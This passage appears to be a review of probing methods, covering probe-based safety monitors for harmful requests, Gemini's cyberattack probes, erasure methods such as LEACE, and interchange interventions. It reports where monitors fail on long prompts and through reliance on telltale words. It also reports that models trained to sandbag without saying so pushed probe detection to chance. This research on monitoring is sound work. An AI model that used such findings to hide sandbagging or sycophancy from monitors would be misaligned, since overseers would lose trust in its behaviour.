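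Harmful and harmless requests are also hard to tell apart when they share a topic. Requests to deploy malware and requests to analyse it after an authorised investigation use much the same vocabulary, but a monitor should flag only the first. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests that were not matched by topic, then tested them on 70 pairs of requests with the same topic and similar wording.

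On five language models, a linear probe based on the difference between the class averages had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on broad test data, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the pairs. At the threshold set on the broad data, it flagged 69 to 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs. Logistic regression, an RBF classifier and an MLP flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests, but detected only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones.

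When Schwarz trained the last three kinds of classifier on matched pairs, their AUROCs on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. The new probes also used a different token, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the linear probe improved along with the nonlinear ones, so a lack of nonlinearity was not the main problem.

### Pooling tokens in the Gemini probes

Oldfield and colleagues averaged the tokens of every prompt and varied the polynomial. In Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues varied how the probe combines tokens, which is called pooling. They trained probes on 3,175 mostly short examples to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on harder inputs, including long conversations, harmless questions about security, and prompts with large amounts of code, averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

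They compared several ways of combining the tokens:

- A mean-pooled linear probe scores every token and averages the scores.
- A moving-average probe uses the same linear scores but keeps a running average that favours recent tokens. Its output is the highest value that this average reaches.
- An attention probe passes each hidden state through a small MLP and then takes a weighted average, with weights that also depend on the hidden states.
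- A rolling attention probe computes such averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest one.
- A MultiMax probe has several scoring vectors. It takes the highest token score for each and adds them up.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to search through about 2,500 more designs. The table gives error rates in per cent. The overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

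| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13 | 0.5 | 8.20 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 75.41 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 87.88 | 0.0 | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Rolling attention | 3.03 | 1.23 | 11.48 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve design | 4.76 | 1.72 | 6.56 | 2.53 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 | 4.92 | 2.38 |
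| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.06 | 0.7 | 19.67 | 2.04 |

The probes in the first two rows are both linear and train in the same way, so comparing them shows how much pooling matters. With a plain average, each of n tokens has a weight of 1/n, so evidence in a few tokens counts for less as the prompt grows. Taking the maximum avoids this and cut the share of long attacks missed from 99% to under 2%. The nonlinear attention probe still missed 88%, because its weighted average also dilutes the evidence.

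Taking the maximum score makes false positives more likely on longer prompts, because they give the probe more chances to produce a high score by accident. The moving-average probe flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations. The rolling-attention probe kept both false positives and false negatives fairly low. It differs from the moving-average probe in its MLP, its learned weights and its windows. The main results do not include an MLP probe with plain averaging, so they do not show how much the nonlinearity itself contributed.

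The study may also understate how well linear probes perform. On 12 public classification tasks, its own linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Their best designs beat the earlier logistic regression by only about 0.03, so on these tasks, changing how a linear probe was trained made more difference than replacing it with another design.

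Training on long prompts also solved the pooling problem for the attention probe, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A cheaper way to reduce errors was to use a language model only for prompts the probe could not classify confidently. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap, and cost roughly a fiftieth as much. None of these methods did much to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

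### Probes that rely on telltale text

A monitor can also score well just by detecting certain words in the text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that simple classifiers based on short sequences of words detected malicious prompts about as well as probes did. Their controlled experiments indicate that the probes had learned trigger words and the typical form of instructions rather than what makes a request harmful.

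*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) examined the same problem in monitors of a model's own behaviour, specifically sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. The text itself often reveals the behaviour, for instance when the system prompt asks for it or the model mentions it in its written reasoning. When the researchers filtered out such text, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

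They also trained models to show a behaviour without describing it. For bias, the probes had an AUROC of 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, the AUROC was 0.51, about chance level, compared with 0.89. This test complements the filtering test because later tokens can carry traces of earlier text even when a probe skips the telltale tokens.

A monitor can reasonably rely on a trigger word if the word keeps appearing in harmful requests and rarely appears in harmless ones. But a simple text filter could use the same cue, and the main reason to read hidden states is to catch harmful requests that such a filter misses. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should compare every new probe with a text-only classifier, using prompts whose wording does not help predict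 the correct label.

Schwarz compared linear probes with text-only classifiers on the matched pairs. A classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.955 after training on other pairs, and adding information from hidden states did not improve on such text-only classifiers. When trained on the broad data instead, the text-only classifiers scored only 0.54 to 0.57 on the pairs, while the linear probes scored 0.70 to 0.86. Hidden states thus seem to contain cues that transfer to new requests better than the words do.

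Oldfield and colleagues compared their polynomial with language models used as monitors, but not with a simple classifier based on words alone. Some of the polynomial's gains could come from combinations of words that such a classifier would also detect.

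## Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

An explanation of a model has to identify what the model uses, whereas a monitor does not. The edits to Othello-GPT's board and to the circle of weekdays tested whether the models used those particular features. A more general method is to remove a property from the hidden states and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Another is to replace the property's value with one from another input and see whether the output changes to match. Both methods need a family of functions to find the property in the hidden state, so researchers have to choose between linear and more powerful families, as they do with probes.

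### Removing part of speech from BERT

If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, it should predict them less well without that information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting linear directions from BERT's last layer:

1. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. They removed the directions that the classifier used. For a single weight vector w of length 1, this replaces h with h − (w·h)w, which has a score of zero.
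3. They trained a new classifier on what was left and removed its directions too. They stopped when a new classifier was at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

Each round removes as many directions as the property has labels. Removing the 12 coarse part-of-speech tags took 22 rounds and deleted 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Deleting a third of the dimensions might damage any model, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In the table, all figures except the number of directions are percentages. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal, because the words were visible in its input.

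| Property | Directions removed | Most common label | Linear probe's accuracy | Words predicted, random removal | Words predicted, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
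| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Removing the 12 coarse tags lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions. Retraining the word-prediction step with the true tags as an extra input raised accuracy to 97%, so the loss of the tags can account for the drop. The evidence that the model uses grammatical relations is much weaker. Removing them required deleting almost every dimension, and deleting that many random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much.

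As one would expect, removing the coarse tags also hurt predictions of conjunctions and determiners much more than predictions of nouns. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. With the tags removed, BERT sometimes predicted "rotate" where the text had "and".

A probe can succeed on a property that the model doesn't need for predicting words. Linear probes for phrase boundaries were about 25 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, yet removing the boundary information did not make word prediction any worse. Elazar and colleagues also report that, across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (an absolute rank correlation of about 0.09). This evidence is less convincing, because raw accuracy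 depends partly on how easy each property is to guess. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy in the table, but it is only 7 points better than always guessing the most common label. If we subtract the most common label's share from each probe's accuracy, the rank correlation rises to 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish whether probe accuracy is related to the damage from removal.

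### Properties that the task does not need

Networks can also encode properties that don't help with the task they are trained on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. Other sets had only singular subjects or only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on ordinary sets of equal size, then probed all of them with an MLP. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in per cent, on a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

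| Property | Varies in the training set | Constant in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. In a related experiment with the full training data, starting from random embeddings lowered the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random embeddings, the probe's accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task.

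Ravichander and colleagues then ran an experiment without natural language. They trained a network to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b begin with the same letter, and inserted a c at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. It became harder to detect as the researchers shrank the hidden state, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information the task does not require.

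These comparisons show that a task's requirements do not determine what a probe can read. But a network can use a feature that its task does not require. For instance, a network trained only on past-tense sentences might still use verb endings to find the verbs.

### Erasing class differences in one step

Removing hundreds of directions makes it hard to tell whether a model's errors come from losing the property or from general damage. *LEACE* (2023) presents a method of the same name that removes far fewer. It relies on a theorem that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state of the inputs is the same for every label.

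The theorem applies to cross-entropy, and the "if" part holds for every convex loss. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group of scores is at least the loss at their average. A linear probe's average score on a class is its score at the class mean, so if all the class means are equal, the probe can do no better than giving every input the same score. When the means differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the cross-entropy.

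Making the means equal only requires removing the directions in which they differ. LEACE whitens the hidden states, removes the directions correlated with the labels, and then reverses the whitening. Of all affine edits that make the means equal, LEACE changes the hidden states least on average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that it removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no property. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, it removed 17 directions. Twenty rounds of the method that Elazar and colleagues used removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

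The two methods also lead to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech. With repeated removal, editing layer 6 harmed word prediction most. With LEACE, editing layer 11 harmed it most, and editing any layer before layer 8 had little effect. Some of the effect of repeated removal probably came from damage to information other than parts of speech.

Because LEACE changes so little, researchers can apply it to every layer of a model at once. The table gives the resulting loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

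| Model | Unchanged | Random directions removed | Part of speech erased | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* interprets these results as strong evidence that language models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. But Pythia 12B did worse after the edits than if it had predicted from token frequencies alone, which a model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still do. The edits must therefore have disrupted other computations too. The control with random directions does not rule this out, because a few random directions probably contain much less of the variation in the hidden states than the directions that separate nouns from verbs.

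### What linear erasure leaves behind

Linear probes fail when the classes have equal means, but a quadratic probe may still succeed. In the simplified version of BlueDot's network, the position s on one axis is 1 or −1 if a text mentions a country and 3 or −3 if it does not. Both classes have a mean of zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but s² still separates them perfectly.

Even a linear score can be somewhat useful here, because the theorem is about loss, not accuracy. A probe that answers "no country" whenever s is above 2 is right 75% of the time. Its AUROC is only 0.5, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that equal means do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose a one-dimensional hidden state h is always 0 in one class, while in the other it is −1 three times out of four and 3 otherwise. Both means are again zero, but the score −h has an AUROC of 0.75.

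If a researcher used LEACE to test whether BlueDot's real network uses the country feature, LEACE would remove at most one direction, determined by whatever tiny difference remained between the class means. That direction need not be the axis that holds the feature, so the network could still detect countries, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it never used the feature.

Protecting a property from quadratic probes is much harder than protecting it from linear ones. A quadratic probe is a linear probe on the coordinates and all products of two coordinates, including squares. By the theorem, the classes must therefore have the same average for each of these, which means that their variances and covariances must match too. In the simplified network, the variances of s are 1 and 9. An affine edit multiplies both by the same factor, so it can make them equal only by replacing s with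 a constant, which would also destroy the food feature. For a probe of degree n, the averages of all products of up to n coordinates would have to match.

Researchers have tried to erase properties nonlinearly with kernels, but according to *LEACE*, erasers fitted with one kernel do not work well against other kernels. The paper conjectures that no practical method can hide a property from every nonlinear probe without damaging the hidden states, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the hidden state could contain the property in encrypted form.

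Elazar and colleagues' experiments give an indirect measure of how much information linear removal leaves behind. They removed the coarse part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT, ran the remaining layers, and trained new linear probes on them. When they edited one of the first seven layers, the new probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than probes on the unedited model, compared with 17 to 46 points when they edited later layers. After the early edits, the layers that followed had therefore computed the tags again from information that the removal had missed. Some or all of that information may have been in the hidden states of the surrounding words rather than the word's own.

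Removing a property from a middle layer may have no effect, either because the model does not use the property or because later layers can reconstruct it. The test is safer at the last layer, where only the word-prediction step follows. If removal does have an effect, the result is still ambiguous, because the removed directions may also carry other properties that correlate with the one under study.

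### Swapping part of a hidden state

An interchange intervention tests a more specific hypothesis, that some part of the hidden state holds a particular variable in the network's calculation. The network processes two inputs, a base and a source. A researcher copies that part of the hidden state from the source run into the base run and lets the network finish. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be what the calculation gives for the base input when that variable is set to its value from the source.

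Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. We hypothesize that it works out whether the first pair matches and stores the result in some part of a layer. In the base input, both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". In the source input, the first pair does not match. If we copy the activations in that part of the layer from the source run into the base run, the network should behave as though only the last pair matched and answer "no". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how often the network and the hypothesized algorithm give the same output after a swap.

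The variable may not occupy a coordinate of its own. Let a and b each be +1 or −1, and let the network store them as

h = (a + b, a − b)

With a = b = 1 in the base and a = b = −1 in the source, the hidden states are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Copying the first coordinate changes both a and b, while copying the second changes nothing. To replace a alone, we first need an invertible map φ that separates the variables. Here it is

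φ(h) = ((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₁ − h₂)/2) = (a, b)

Swapping the first entry of φ(h) gives (−1, 1), and reversing the map gives the edited hidden state (0, −2).

In real networks, researchers have to find the map. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the map by gradient descent until the swaps produce the predicted outputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the map's output contains a block of coordinates for each variable and one more for everything else. The original method used only rotations, so each block corresponded to a set of directions in the hidden state. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) added a learned mask, so training also determines how many coordinates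 each variable needs.

This search found perfect alignments in two small experiments, one on whether objects are equal and one on whether one word implies another. In the second, however, the block for the relation could be split into smaller parts that represented the individual words, so the network had not necessarily stored the relation as a unit. The equality relation could not be split this way.

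### With an unrestricted map, any algorithm fits

A map that decides what to swap has the same freedom as a probe that decides what to read. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
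2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from running the network on real inputs. In the proof, the map φ works like a lookup table. It turns each hidden state into two parts, the value of the algorithm's variable and a label that identifies the input. Such a map exists because every input has its own hidden state. If a swap changes the variable, the result combines the source's value with the base's label, which no real input does. The inverse map can therefore send this combination to any unused hidden state, and by the third assumption there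 is one from which the network gives the output that the algorithm requires. Combinations that do come from real inputs must return to their original hidden states, where the network already gives the right output by the fifth assumption.

Pimentel, a co-author of this paper, also relied on the second assumption to argue that a sentence's hidden states contain everything about its syntax. The assumption made a perfect probe possible in that argument whatever the network had learned, and it makes a perfect intervention possible here even if the network's own calculation has nothing to do with the algorithm.

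Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such a map, since the theorem proves only that one exists. They used the Pythia language models and sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Anna". The hypothetical algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second person named gives the coin. For the nonlinear maps, they used invertible neural networks of different depths.

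In models with completely random weights, a deep enough map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Such models cannot do the task at all, so they do not even meet the theorem's fifth assumption. Evidently the map itself had learned to produce the right names. On Pythia-410M, the simplest map that worked depended on how far the model's training had progressed:

| Map | Accuracy over the course of the model's training |
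|---|---|
| 8-layer nonlinear | Near-perfect throughout, including with random weights |
| 4-layer nonlinear | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| 1- or 2-layer nonlinear | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

The model itself began to solve the task at about step 3,000. The linear map's accuracy followed the model's much more closely than the deeper maps' accuracy did.

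Another experiment tested the method on networks whose algorithm was known. One can compute "(A and B) or (B and C)" directly, or as "B and (A or C)". Both versions always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the intermediate steps of the first version and another to store those of the second. With linear maps, the right algorithm had near-perfect accuracy in both networks, while the wrong one had about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms had near-perfect accuracy in both networks, so the test could no longer identify which algorithm each network used.

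Nonlinear maps also did not show where a calculation happened. On a version of the four-object task, linear maps became much less accurate at the network's third layer, while nonlinear maps worked about equally well at every layer.

### Which maps to allow

Interventions need a restricted family of maps, just as probes need a restricted family of functions, because success is uninformative if we allow every map. But if we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

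It is unclear how much it matters if a test misses nonlinear variables. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no pretrained large language model was then known to use a variable that it stored nonlinearly. The onion representations that Csordás and colleagues found were in small recurrent networks. But researchers have mostly searched language models with linear maps, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that such variables are rare.

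A simple, fixed nonlinear map is another option besides rotations and deep networks. In the simplified version of BlueDot's network, the sign of s indicates whether a text mentions a food, and its size indicates whether the text mentions a country. Take a base text that mentions a food but no country (s = 3) and a source text that mentions a country but no food (s = −1). To change only "country", we need s = 1, but copying the whole coordinate from the source gives −1 and changes "food" as well. If a map first separates s into its sign and its size, we can copy the size alone. This map is nonlinear, but it has no adjustable weights, so it can't memorise inputs. Its success would therefore be much better evidence than that of an eight-layer network.

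For researchers with no such hypothesis, Sutter and colleagues point to remedies that earlier work proposed for probes, such as selectivity and plots of accuracy against complexity. None of these identifies the one correct level of complexity. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe the features are linear, and otherwise studying how accuracy changes with the map's complexity.

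Restricting the maps does not guarantee a unique explanation either. Sutter and colleagues, summarising earlier work, note that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is. That also requires specifying which part of the network corresponds to which variable.

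### New inputs and random networks as checks

A lookup table should fail on inputs it doesn't contain. The test sentences for the random Pythia models were new, but they reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even a complex map failed on the random version of Pythia-410M. On the trained version, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map was reasonably accurate. Apparently, the random model's map had depended on particular names, while the trained model's maps had captured something more general.

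Testing the map on new inputs is the best reply to the theorem, which does not cover them. But a map that computes the answer itself can still pass this test. In the four-object task, every object is a list of random numbers, so the test inputs share no objects with the training inputs. Nonlinear maps on networks with random weights still reached more than 80% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. The map can learn a general rule for comparing two objects that also works on new ones. A useful test has to change whatever the map could have learned by itself, and the researcher may not know what that is.

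A random network is a useful comparison because it has not learned any algorithm. If a family of maps works equally well on random and trained networks, its success on the trained network is not evidence of what training produced. The eight-layer maps fail this check when the names overlap, and the linear maps pass it. However, the difference between the two scores is hard to interpret. With nonlinear maps, the two smallest Pythia models had lower accuracy after full training than with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' hidden states end up concentrated in a few directions, which makes the relevant information harder to extract. Accuracy on control tasks for probes has a similar weakness.

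Even the linear maps may have learned part of the task, since their interchange intervention accuracy was in some cases higher than the network's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis for this task, but that they cannot justify this intuition formally.

### Hidden states that matter but that a probe cannot sort

Hidden states can contain information the model could use even when a probe fails to read it. For example, forecasts from Google's TimesFM 3 followed a trend's slope, although probes could not read it well. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found another example by labelling hidden states according to their effect on the model.

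The researchers first had a model answer questions step by step and saved its hidden states as it did so. Then they asked each question again, requesting only the answer, and replaced the last hidden state of the prompt with one of the saved states. They labeled a saved state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. Finally, they trained linear probes to predict these labels, which record the result of an intervention.

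Across 25 tasks, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.84 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The exception was Causal Judgement, a set of questions about cause and effect, where the AUROC on Qwen was 0.52, barely above chance. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas also averaged the recovering states, subtracted half the average of the failed ones, and rotated the prompt's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction. The model's accuracy on Causal Judgement rose to 86%, compared with 56% when it answered directly and 55% when it reasoned step by step. The hidden states differed in ways that strongly affected the answer, although the probe could not classify them.

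The differences may still have been linear, because the researchers built a separate direction for each question, while the probe had to use one direction for the whole task. When they averaged the directions within each task, the benefit disappeared, and Qwen's mean accuracy over the 25 tasks was 50%, compared with 52% for direct answers.

One possible explanation resembles the problem with colours in Othello-GPT. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and one direction in the hidden state determines which one the model gives. A state that pushes the model towards A counts as recovering if the right answer is A and as failed if it is B. Within one question the direction is clear, but over many questions the two cases cancel, so a linear probe has no consistent direction to find. A quadratic probe could succeed only if the hidden state also encoded which answer was right. This explanation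 cannot apply to every task with two answers, since linear probes worked much better on others. The 86% does not measure how well the model could do unaided, because the researchers used the correct answers to sort the states.

Probes trained differently on the same hidden states can support opposite conclusions. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied two Qwen3 models' wrong solutions to mathematics problems. They distinguished solutions that one step had made almost impossible to rescue from solutions that the model could still have corrected. To find that step, they repeatedly restarted the model partway through a solution and checked how often it reached the right answer. On the larger model, a probe trained to predict whether answers were correct gave a randomly chosen unrecoverable solution a higher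 score than a randomly chosen recoverable one with a probability of 0.76. For a probe trained mainly on the success rates of the restarts, the probability was 0.40.

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe on the smaller model to locate the fatal step. In ten runs, it never beat a simple rule that guessed the step from the length of the solution. This may be because the labels came from only a few restarts per step and, for about half of the solutions, the hidden state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one. An average of five such probes did beat the rule under one of two training settings, so the hidden states probably contain some information about the step. The researchers did not edit the hidden states, so the experiment does not show whether the model uses that information.
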